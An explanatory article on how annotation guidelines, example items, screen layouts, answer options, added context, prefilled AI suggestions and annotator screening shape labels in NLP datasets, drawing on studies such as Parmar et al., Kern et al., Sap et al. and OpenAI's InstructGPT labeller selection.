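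A model can do well on a benchmark by learning its dominant question pattern. Parmar and colleagues tested this on seven of the benchmarks. They split the test items by whether they had this pattern, then fine-tuned models on either the full training set or only the training items that had it. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Model size | Training data | Pattern items | Other items | Relative drop |
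|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pattern items only | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Base | All items | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| Large | Pattern items only | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| Large | All items | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

The models in the table are two sizes of T5, a general language model, with one exception that affects the comparison. For DROP, which tests arithmetic on passages, Parmar and colleagues used a specialised model called Numnet+ and counted its results in the "base" averages. When trained on pattern items alone, Numnet+ scored 75.7 on pattern items and 31.8 on the others. Without DROP, the drop for T5-base is about 16% after training on pattern items and about 10% after training on all items. T5-large still has a smaller drop in both cases. But the researchers also tested BART, another language model, and after training on all items, both its base and large versions scored about 10%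 lower on items without the pattern, so a larger model was not always less sensitive.

Items without the pattern may also just be harder. A question that asks for a name, for instance, has a short answer that is easy to recognise. Adding the missing kinds of question to the training data is a more informative test. Excluding DROP, this raised T5-base's score by about 4 points on items without the pattern and less than 1 point on items with it. The model also had more data in total, which complicates the comparison, but extra data alone would probably have helped with both kinds of item.

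QUOREF shows how the pattern can raise a published score. After training on all items, T5-base scored 86.7 on questions with the pattern and 73.1 on the rest. With 60% of the test questions following the pattern, its overall score is

0.60 × 86.7 + 0.40 × 73.1 = 81.3

Now suppose that only 8% of the test questions had followed the pattern, as in the questions that the graduate students wrote without examples. If the model did equally well on each kind of question as before, its score would be

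0.08 × 86.7 + 0.92 × 73.1 = 74.2

The seven-point difference comes from the mix of questions, since the model is the same in both calculations. A second test set collected under the same instructions would not expose the problem, because it would have a similar mix.

T5 and BART date from around 2020, and the larger T5 model has 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The gaps therefore don't indicate how today's models would score. The finding that workers copy the examples does not depend on which model a researcher later trains.

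### What the examples can and can't explain

Parmar and colleagues cite earlier papers that looked for the cause of bias in the annotators. One of these, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), had already pointed to the instructions. It studied SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. To create the dataset, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

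Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of the three labels a sentence had without showing it the caption. Since the label depends on how the sentence relates to the caption, the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which would have been right 34.3% of the time. It was right 67% of the time, and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI, a later dataset with texts from many genres.

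To find the words that gave the labels away, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if a word and a label occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. "Animal" and "outdoors" scored high for sentences that were definitely true. Sentences that might be true often added a cause or a purpose. "Nobody" and "no" were signs of a contradiction.

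The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", giving "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one. The true sentence uses the general words "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, while the possible one adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the example had probably primed the annotators. It may also have influenced sentence length, though they did not suggest this. The true sentence has four words and the possible one eight, and true sentences in the dataset also tend to be shorter than possible ones. But workers might have produced this pattern without the example, since leaving out details is an easy way to keep a sentence true.

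The negations probably come from the task itself, because the quickest way to write something "definitely not true" is to put "not" or "nobody" into a true sentence. The example can't explain them, since its contradicting sentence, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features for contradictions in a model that sees only the new sentence, so these words are still among the clearest signs of a contradiction. Replacing the dogs with a better example would probably not have solved this problem.

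An experiment in which the same people did two versions of a task gives more direct evidence that the task can change how they write. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, used a dataset in which workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote both a sensible ending and an incoherent one. A classifier that saw only a single ending, without the story, identified its type 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Given both endings to the same story, it told them apart 72.4% of the time. The incoherent endings were slightly shorter and used more negative words, such as "hates". Someone who read only those endings might have attributed the negativity to the writers' temperament, but the same workers had written the sensible endings.

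Annotators also differ from one another in what they write, and these differences are harder to attribute to a guideline that everyone shared. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three benchmarks in which a small number of workers had written most of the items. Adding the writer's identity to a model's input raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2% to 56.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, a model could often identify the most productive writers from their questions alone.

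Geva and colleagues tested models on questions by people whose work was not in the training data. For every group of new writers, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Harder questions could have caused this drop, so for the most productive writers they moved some of each person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the rest then rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had needed to learn that person's way of writing. The same change made little difference on MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 items.

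If all the writers read the same instructions, the instructions can't directly explain why one writer's questions differ from another's. They could still contribute indirectly if they show several forms of question. One writer may adopt the first form and another the third, and each would then have a recognisable style that came from the requester. Geva and colleagues did not compare the questions with the instructions, so their results neither support nor rule out this explanation.

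*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, which Mor Geva co-wrote, recommends using different annotators for the training and test sets. This helps guard against the habits of individual annotators, but not against instruction bias, because the new annotators read the same examples and copy the same forms. *Don't Blame the Annotator*, which Geva also co-wrote, presents its findings as an extension of the earlier paper. The two accounts are compatible, since a dataset can easily have both problems.

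### Examples that change during the work

It is better to prevent bias while workers are still writing, because cleaning up a dataset afterwards is difficult. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two kinds of sentence instead.

Parmar and colleagues suggest giving workers many varied examples, or showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of earlier contributions. They also advise requesters to look for recurring word patterns during collection. Having many examples is unlikely to be enough by itself, and variety among them probably matters more. Workers amplified the pattern in QUOREF despite its 11 examples, and in CLARIQ, a set of clarifying questions, despite its 18.

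*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) used something close to the growing pool to collect stereotypes about nationalities from 83 people. Each participant saw a nationality paired with an attribute, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add new associations. These went into the pool for others to see, and the software favoured pairs from places close to the participant's own.

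In the resulting dataset, 29.74% of attributes had no close match in five other collections of stereotypes and social biases, compared with 27.78% in HESEIA, an earlier Latin American dataset whose guidelines had fixed examples. Ivetta and colleagues hypothesize that fixed examples may have kept people to the most obvious stereotypes, but a difference of about two percentage points between datasets with different participants and very different sizes is weak evidence for this. A pool also carries a risk, because later participants can copy early contributions that become examples.

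Jiang and colleagues tested a related method in which workers sometimes rewrote another worker's paraphrase instead of the original sentence. Compared with the standard version, the variety score rose from 68 to 74, but the share of correct paraphrases fell from 74% to 68% as the meaning drifted from one rewrite to the next. A requester who uses workers' contributions as prompts has to check them against the original task.

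Replacing the workers with a language model does not avoid the problem either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had language models write the sentences for datasets like SNLI. Starting with "There" became a strong sign that a sentence was definitely true, and the researchers think the models may have copied the word from examples in their prompts. The true sentence in SNLI's own guideline also starts with "There", but the word is a weaker sign in the sentences that people wrote for SNLI.

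### From writing questions to judging posts

These experiments mostly concern questions, paraphrases and captions with no political content, so extending their results to judgements about hate speech or bias is an inference. Annotators who rate posts don't write sentences, so they can't copy an example's wording, but examples can still suggest to them what counts as hateful or biased. If every hateful example in a guideline contained a slur, annotators might judge the post about the street going downhill acceptable because it looks nothing like the examples. If the examples all concerned hostility to one group, annotators might be slower to recognise hostility to another, and the labels would then look politically one-sided.

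Annotators with firm views might ignore such examples, or they might rely on them heavily when a post is ambiguous. To find out, a requester would have to keep the rule and the posts the same and randomly vary only the examples. Kern and colleagues' hate speech tutorial contained sample tweets, but their experiment varied the screen, not the examples. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues studied how the mix of training questions affects workers' judgements of search results. Workers who have just seen nine irrelevant results out of ten may come to expect irrelevant results. However, rating search results is again very different from labelling political content.

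Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, found stereotyped associations in the sentences that workers wrote for SNLI, and argued that the method of collecting them was prone to amplifying such associations. One caption in the dataset describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. Asked for a sentence that might be true, a worker wrote that she was selling them "to help provide for her family". The guideline's example about the puppies and the stick also added a purpose. The worker may have taken the idea of adding a purpose from the requester, but had to invent the purpose itself, and an assumption about women could enter the data at that step.

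## How screen layout, answer options and added context move labels

A requester can change the labels by rearranging the screen, even if the definition and examples stay the same. Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. The term also covers wording and examples, but layout is a particularly clean test because rearranging the screen gives annotators no new information about what hate speech is. Adding a list of answer options, a note about a post's author or a prefilled answer is a less clean test, because each can suggest which label is right.

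### One screen or several

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to the five versions of the hate speech task, and the groups had no meaningful demographic imbalance. The versions differed only in how they arranged two judgements: whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both options and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
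| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators chose the "hate speech" label a quarter more often in the fourth layout than in the first. In a dataset of 9,000 labels, that is about 600 more "hate speech" labels from people who had read the same definition. Politics is unlikely to explain the difference, because annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, with about 180 people in each group.

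Annotators who used the single screen assigned the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They point out that survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, and annotators may have done the same here. An annotator who has ticked "hate speech" may see no need to tick "offensive language" as well, but has to answer both questions when each has its own screen.

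The direction of the effect is less predictable. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), by Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and others, had already compared one screen with two. In the figures Kern and colleagues cite from it, annotators using one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. On two screens, the rates were 46.6% and 35.4% with hate speech first, and 39.3% and 33.8% with offensive language first. Splitting the task lowered the rate of offensive language in 2022 but raised it in the later experiment. Kern and colleagues write that the effect of order reversed when the questions swapped places, but by these figures, both rates were higher when the hate speech question came first.

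A requester who inherits an old dataset can't correct for its screen layout by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because the right correction seems to depend on the material and the annotators. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that both the annotators' first language and the choice between one screen and two significantly affected the labels in the 2022 experiment.

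### How much of the disagreement comes from the layout

Two layouts with similar positive rates may still produce different labels for the same tweet. To check this, Kern and colleagues compared each tweet's majority label between pairs of layouts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech.

These seemingly low values have no baseline. The researchers did not collect a second set of labels under the same layout, so we don't know how closely two such sets would agree. Suppose 40% of available annotators would call a tweet hateful under any layout. A majority of three annotators would then call it hateful about 35% of the time, and two separate groups of three would reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. The sample probably contained many such tweets, since the researchers chose it to cover varying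 levels of disagreement among earlier annotators.

Even one annotator's labels are an unstable baseline. In experiments on four language tasks in *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators often contradicted their earlier answers when they labelled the same items again.

For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the single-screen layout and each of the other four, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. Random inconsistency should lower alpha by similar amounts for all pairs, so this gap is better evidence of a layout effect than the low values themselves. The hate speech labels show no such gap.

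### What the models learned

The model results are consistent with this. Kern and colleagues trained BERT ten times on the labels from each layout and tested the models on labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. On the combined test labels, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language, where the single-screen models scored lowest, and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech.

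The models did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on. They should have if each layout had led annotators to a distinct idea of hate speech. One possible reason is that layout affects how readily people say yes more than which tweets seem worst to them. The researchers' other measure, ROC-AUC, would not show such a change in a model, because it depends only on how the model ranks the tweets. If all of a model's scores rose by the same amount, its ROC-AUC would stay the same, but a forum that deletes every post scored above a fixed threshold would delete more posts.

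Models trained on labels from different layouts agreed with one another more than the labels did. For hate speech, alpha was 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions and 0.48 to 0.60 between the labels. Training on thousands of labels probably averaged out much of the inconsistency among small groups of annotators. The single screen still affected predictions of offensive language. The model trained on single-screen labels had an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75 with the other models, which had alphas of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another.

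### Earlier items and later ones

In the two layouts that made annotators go through all their tweets twice, the share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower on the second pass, and the share labelled hate speech was 1.7 points lower. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second set of labels.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), a follow-up study from the same group, examined how annotators' labels change as they complete more tweets. According to Beck, they became significantly less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive, though the effect was small. Tired annotators may choose whichever answer requires less thought, or people may get used to crude language and raise their threshold.

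Even a small effect of this kind can create a false difference between groups. Suppose younger annotators tend to stop after 20 tweets while older ones complete all 50. The older group will have a lower positive rate, even if both groups would give the same answers at every position in the task. A researcher who compares the rates without accounting for position could mistake the gap for a generational difference in values.

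The previous item can also affect how an annotator labels the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found signs of this in three datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. Annotators may be more likely to repeat the label they just gave, or more likely to switch, and a poor item can raise or lower the rating of the one that follows. One possible explanation for switching is the gambler's fallacy. An annotator who expects about half the posts to be hateful, and has just marked four in a row as hateful, may hesitate to mark the fifth because another hateful post seems unlikely.

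Adding annotators doesn't remove order effects if they all see the items in the same order. They will all read the post about the street going downhill right after the same post, perhaps one full of slurs that makes it look mild. If each annotator gets a different random order, they will still compare neighbouring posts, but the comparisons won't consistently push one post's labels in the same direction.

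### Changes to the answer options

Small changes in a prompt can change how a language model labels text. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked whether people react in the same way. They wrote a basic instruction for each task and altered one feature at a time, such as the order of the answer options or the punctuation. They expected only some of these changes to affect people.

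In the human part of the study, Prolific workers either rated how offensive a text was or chose the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. A dash means the researchers did not test the change with people on that task.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness ratings | Emotion labels |
|---|---|---|
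| Same options in reverse order | Significant | – |
| Finer or coarser set of options | Significant | – |
| Options of different intensity | Significant | – |
| Synonyms for the options | – | Significant |
| Typing errors in the options | – | Significant |
| Request for a confidence score | Significant | Not significant |
| Request to answer carefully | Not significant | Significant |
| Added definition of the task | – | Not significant |
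| Altered conjunction | Not significant | Not significant |

All five changes to the options had a significant effect. Some of that effect is unavoidable, since people given different options can't produce quite the same spread of answers. Reversing the list is more revealing because the options stayed the same. Li and colleagues emphasise that people were less sensitive than language models to reversed options and typing errors, but each change still had a significant effect in the one task where it was tested with people.

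The significance tests may overstate the evidence, because Li and colleagues pooled the results for all the texts and treated them as independent. Each worker labelled 20 texts, so one unusual worker could affect 20 results. The tests also show only that the answers differed, so a requester can't conclude from them that, for example, putting the most offensive option first makes annotators harsher. Li and colleagues add that some workers may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task, which would have hidden part of the effect.

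One result seems to contradict the idea that people are steadier than models. To compare the answers under two versions of the instructions, Li and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of answer shares, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. Its average over both tasks was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the models.

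The researchers had ten human answers for each text and version but 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. Suppose that exactly half of all annotators would call a text offensive under any instructions. The share calling it offensive would still differ by about 18 percentage points, on average, between two groups of ten, and by about 6 points between two groups of 100. The formula counts these chance differences as divergence.

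Li and colleagues also think sample size is the likely reason. They point out that human divergence hardly varied from one change to another, with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the models. If the instructions had caused most of the human divergence, it should have been much larger for some changes than for others. A second group of ten people working under the original instructions would have shown how much divergence to expect from chance. The layout experiment lacked the same kind of baseline.

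### Telling annotators who wrote the post

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that widely used hate speech datasets are biased against Black speakers. They studied two large collections of tweets, and Kern and colleagues later took the tweets for their layout experiment from one of them. Sap, Card and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, using a model based on word use, location and census data. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

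Models trained on the labels showed the same bias. A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly called 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English that the researchers associate with white speakers. The annotators had judged the tweets without knowing anything about the writers, and some expressions that sound hostile to an outsider are ordinary among Black Americans. Missing context may therefore have contributed to the bias, even if prejudice did too.

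Sap and colleagues tested whether more information would change the labels. They selected 1,351 tweets, recruited separate Mechanical Turk workers for each of three versions of the task, and collected five labels per tweet in each version. The control version showed only the tweet. The second added the tweet's likely dialect, and the third gave the writer's likely race, for instance "likely Black/African American". Workers judged whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives their answers for tweets in African American English.

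| Information shown | "Yes", offensive to me | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "No", not offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% | 41.4% |

With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average score for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers saw either the dialect or the writer's likely race. The average for "offensive to me" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they saw the likely race. The drop was smaller when they saw the dialect, and it was not significant.

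All three groups were between 72% and 77% white, so the drop can't have come from recruiting many more Black workers. People from the same pool labelled far fewer of these tweets offensive after the requester changed what the screen showed. If the original requesters had shown the same information, their datasets might have had much less racial bias, even with the same annotators.

However, both versions also included an instruction that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, with examples of expressions that are harmless in African American English. The version with the writer's race also had a table of labelled examples, including two posts by Black writers that the researchers had marked as not toxic. The workers may therefore have been following a rule, and the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing who wrote the tweet from the effect of being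 told how to judge it.

Sap and colleagues also suggest that some workers may have held back because they did not want to seem prejudiced. In that case, the labels would have changed without any change in the workers' reactions. The published shares cover only tweets in African American English, so we can't tell how far the gap between dialects narrowed and how far workers just became more lenient in general.

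The annotators were still partly responsible. The missing information mattered because many of them either didn't recognise the dialect or didn't take it into account, and annotators who grew up with it might have needed no note. But unfamiliarity with a dialect is different from hostility to its speakers, and a requester can address unfamiliarity without replacing anyone. Sap and others studied annotators' beliefs in a separate paper in 2022.

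### Too little context and too much

Context can also distort labels that are explicitly about politics. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the writers of 562 tweets from the 2016 American election supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Many of the tweets contained little evidence either way. One read "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation", which a supporter of either candidate might have written, although the writer's profile expressed enthusiasm for Clinton.

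Workers saw each tweet in one of six contexts: alone, with part of the writer's profile, with the full profile, with two earlier tweets, with two earlier political tweets, or with the party in the writer's voter registration. At least three workers labelled each tweet in each context. The majority label was the same in all six contexts for only 43% of the tweets.

Part of that disagreement is due to chance, as in the layout experiment. Joseph and colleagues report that, within each context, an average of 82% to 88% of the labels for a tweet matched the majority, compared with 77% when they pooled the labels from all the contexts. This comparison also exaggerates the effect of context, because the share of labels matching the majority tends to be higher among three people than among 18. If each worker independently had a 70% chance of choosing one label and a 30% chance of choosing the other,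 an average of 79% of labels would match the majority in groups of three, but only about 70% in groups of 18.

The kinds of mistake that workers made are more informative. Joseph and colleagues built a statistical model, ConStance, that treats a label as the product of two distortions. A writer's true position y first becomes s, the position that a perfect annotator would infer from the available context. A real annotator may then give a different label, r. The probability of label r from annotator a in context c is

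P(r) = Σ γ(y, s) × α(s, r), added up over every possible s

Here γ describes the distortion that comes from context c, and α describes the one that comes from annotator a. The researchers estimated that even a perfect annotator who saw only the tweet would recognise a Trump supporter about 65% of the time, and would otherwise choose "neutral". Now imagine an annotator who reports what they infer 90% of the time and turns "neutral" into "Trump" 5% of the time. The probability that this person labels a Trump supporter correctly is

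0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.60

Replacing the annotator with a perfect one would raise this to 0.65. Keeping the same annotator but showing enough context to make the writer's position obvious would raise it to 0.90. The annotator in this example is invented, but a requester could similarly waste money on better annotators when the screen is the main problem.

Joseph and colleagues could estimate the two distortions separately because each worker labelled 40 tweets spread at random over the contexts. If every worker had seen only one context, the model could hardly have separated the effect of a worker's strictness from the effect of an uninformative screen.

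Workers who saw only the tweet, or the tweet with a profile, chose "neutral" too often. Those who saw the writer's party made the opposite mistake, labelling people as Clinton or Trump supporters whom the model classified as neutral. The researchers read 90 of the disputed tweets and concluded that these workers had often paid too little attention to the text. A critic who saw only the labels might think the workers were partisans who saw politics everywhere, without knowing that the requester had told them each writer's party.

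Differences between annotators also mattered. Joseph and colleagues investigated 318 other Twitter users in detail, decided which candidate each one supported, and used these decisions to test classifiers trained on the workers' labels. The best classifier trained on simple majority votes had an F1 score of 0.71. Accounting only for differences between annotators raised the score to 0.75, as did accounting only for differences between contexts. Accounting for both raised it to 0.77. On log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), the annotator-only version scored 0.57 and the context-only version 0.65. However, the annotator differences in the model are general habits of error, and they did not compare these with the workers' own politics.

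### Answers that are already filled in

Many requesters now have an AI system label the items and pay people to check the labels. This saves time, but the annotator sees an answer before thinking about the item. Agreeing also takes less work than disagreeing if the annotator has to explain or replace an answer they reject.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 American participants recruited through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they knew which ones were wrong.

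The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect figure.

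Participants who had to supply a replacement rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra effort changed the kind of mistake participants made but had no clear effect on how many. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures had a consistent effect.

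The design would matter more in a task where one kind of mistake has political consequences. Suppose an AI system prefills "not hateful" for every doubtful post, and annotators who disagree must name the group under attack and give a reason. If they react as the participants in this experiment did, they will leave some hateful posts unmarked to avoid the extra work. Prefilling "hateful" and requiring the same work to disagree would push the labels the other way. In both cases, the dataset would partly reproduce the AI system's lean while appearing to record human opinion. High agreement among annotators would offer little reassurance, because they all saw the same suggestion, as Beck and colleagues note.

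A week before the task, some participants in the experiment had also completed a short survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate and caught more of the wrong figures than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Each table had a correct answer, so annotators' beliefs can affect labels even when there is little room for opinion about the item.

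That result is weaker than the one about effort, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Sceptics may also be more careful people, or know more about reading tables. Only 1,230 participants, fewer than half of the total, completed the survey. Demographic characteristics also predicted accuracy to some extent. For example, people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than those under 35.

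The relevant attitude was also specific to the task. It affected how people treated the prefilled answers, but a survey of party allegiance might have missed it, and it could not have had this effect if the requester had left the field blank. How much the suggestions themselves changed the answers is unknown because every participant saw them. To find out, a requester can have some annotators label a random sample of the items from scratch and compare their answers with those from annotators who saw the suggestions.

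## How screening and feedback hold annotators to the requester's reading

Requesters also influence labels after annotators have answered. They check the answers, reject some, and stop giving work to people who make too many mistakes, mainly to catch careless work. But a requester can only call an answer wrong by comparing it with another answer, often their own. If a post has more than one reasonable reading, these checks can produce a dataset in which every annotator seems to share the requester's view.

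### From one reading to an apparent consensus

Suppose a requester considers the post about the street going downhill hateful. Applicants first take a qualification test containing similar posts, and those who answer "not hateful" too often don't get the job. Those who pass then find gold questions, which the requester has already answered, mixed in with their ordinary work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) calls gold questions a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), for example, crowd workers judged references from an online database in sets of six, two of which had gold answers. If a worker's answers did not match the gold answers, the researchers marked their contributions for rejection.

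Annotators often aren't paid for rejected work. An annotator who has lost money for labelling one sneer about a neighbourhood "not hateful" has a good reason to label the next one "hateful", whatever they think of it. Annotators can thus learn parts of the requester's reading that are not in the guideline.

Annotators who are unsure can sometimes ask the requester, whose reply settles the question for everyone who sees it. Some teams also settle disputed items in adjudication meetings. If the requester or a manager has the last word, the meeting replaces several opinions with one. A later majority vote will then return the requester's reading, and it will look as if several people reached it independently.

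Feedback changes how annotators answer, but exclusion can raise agreement without any annotator changing an answer, because it changes who is answering.

In a hypothetical task, ten annotators label the same 100 posts. Twenty posts contain slurs or threats, and another 20 express contempt for a group without either. Four annotators label all 40 hateful, and five label only the posts with slurs or threats hateful. The last annotator answers "not hateful" every time without reading the posts. The requester excludes anyone who misses a gold question.

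| Gold questions (invented example) | Annotators left | Positive rate | Average agreement between two annotators | Hateful by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 26% | 85% | 20 posts |
| A threat, with the answer "hateful" | 9 | 29% | 89% | 20 posts |
| The threat, and the street post as "hateful" | 4 | 40% | 100% | 40 posts |
| The threat, and the street post as "not hateful" | 5 | 20% | 100% | 20 posts |

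Using the threat as the only test question removes just the person who isn't reading. Adding the street post also removes everyone who disagrees with the requester about contempt without slurs. The remaining annotators then all agree, whichever answer the requester chose, but the positive rate is twice as high with one answer as with the other. Real gold sets contain more questions and usually allow some mistakes, so the effect would normally be smaller.

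If these readings correlate with political views, excluding annotators also changes the political makeup of the team. A survey of the four annotators in the third row might find that they are all liberals, and a critic might blame their views for the high positive rate. The critic would be partly right, since people with other views might have labelled the posts differently, but the requester excluded those people by using the gold question.

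### How OpenAI chose its labellers

OpenAI described this kind of selection in some detail when it trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it improved with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They chose them from a larger pool using four criteria:

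- **Sensitive speech.** The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, marking anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual and political material. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- **Rankings.** Candidates ranked several model answers by quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- **Writing.** Candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
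- **Range.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic characteristics.

The researchers used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff for sensitive speech and rankings, and a score of 6 for writing, but made the final choice subjectively. A candidate who read every item carefully but disagreed with them about what counts as sensitive would have been at a disadvantage. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how mismatches between researchers' and labellers' intentions can lead to low-quality feedback, and presents this screening as a response. On that view, feedback may count as low-quality simply because the labeller disagrees with the researchers.

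After hiring the labellers, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy OpenAI's, as well as the labellers'. They also call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

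The project's instructions required contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank a helpful but risky answer first in the training data and lower in the evaluations without any change of values.

InstructGPT may have learned at least one habit from a labelling instruction. It sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. A user might have attributed the hedging to timid annotators. The researchers did not test their explanation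 by collecting rankings without that instruction.

Unlike in the invented example, the screened labellers agreed with one another less often (72.6% of the time) than a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test (77.3%). If both groups ranked similar material, screening did not raise agreement. It might still have narrowed judgements of sensitive speech, but these figures can't confirm that, because only about 7% of the prompts used to collect training rankings had sensitive content.

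The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did, so this preference doesn't seem to depend on screening. In another check, the researchers split the screened labellers into five groups and trained models to predict the rankings of four groups at a time. The models were right 72.4% of the time for labellers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% for those in the remaining group. The labellers' preferences were evidently similar, but all of them had passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers, so this check doesn't show whether they would have been similar otherwise.

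### Whose categories prevail at work

Fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues in Buenos Aires and Sofia shows how correction works from day to day. In one Sofia project, annotators outlined and classified car damage in photographs for a Spanish client. Most of the team worked from home and sent questions to a colleague named Ali, who reviewed their pictures every day. When their labels were inconsistent, he called them into the office to work through the task together. The company's founder valued these "alignment meetings" for what she called "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

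Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that when she could not answer a question, she asked the team leader, then the quality department, and finally the client, who had the last word. In an earlier project, she had been sure of her own interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Miceli and colleagues found that annotators at both companies resolved doubts more by asking a superior than by discussing them with each other. People at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects.

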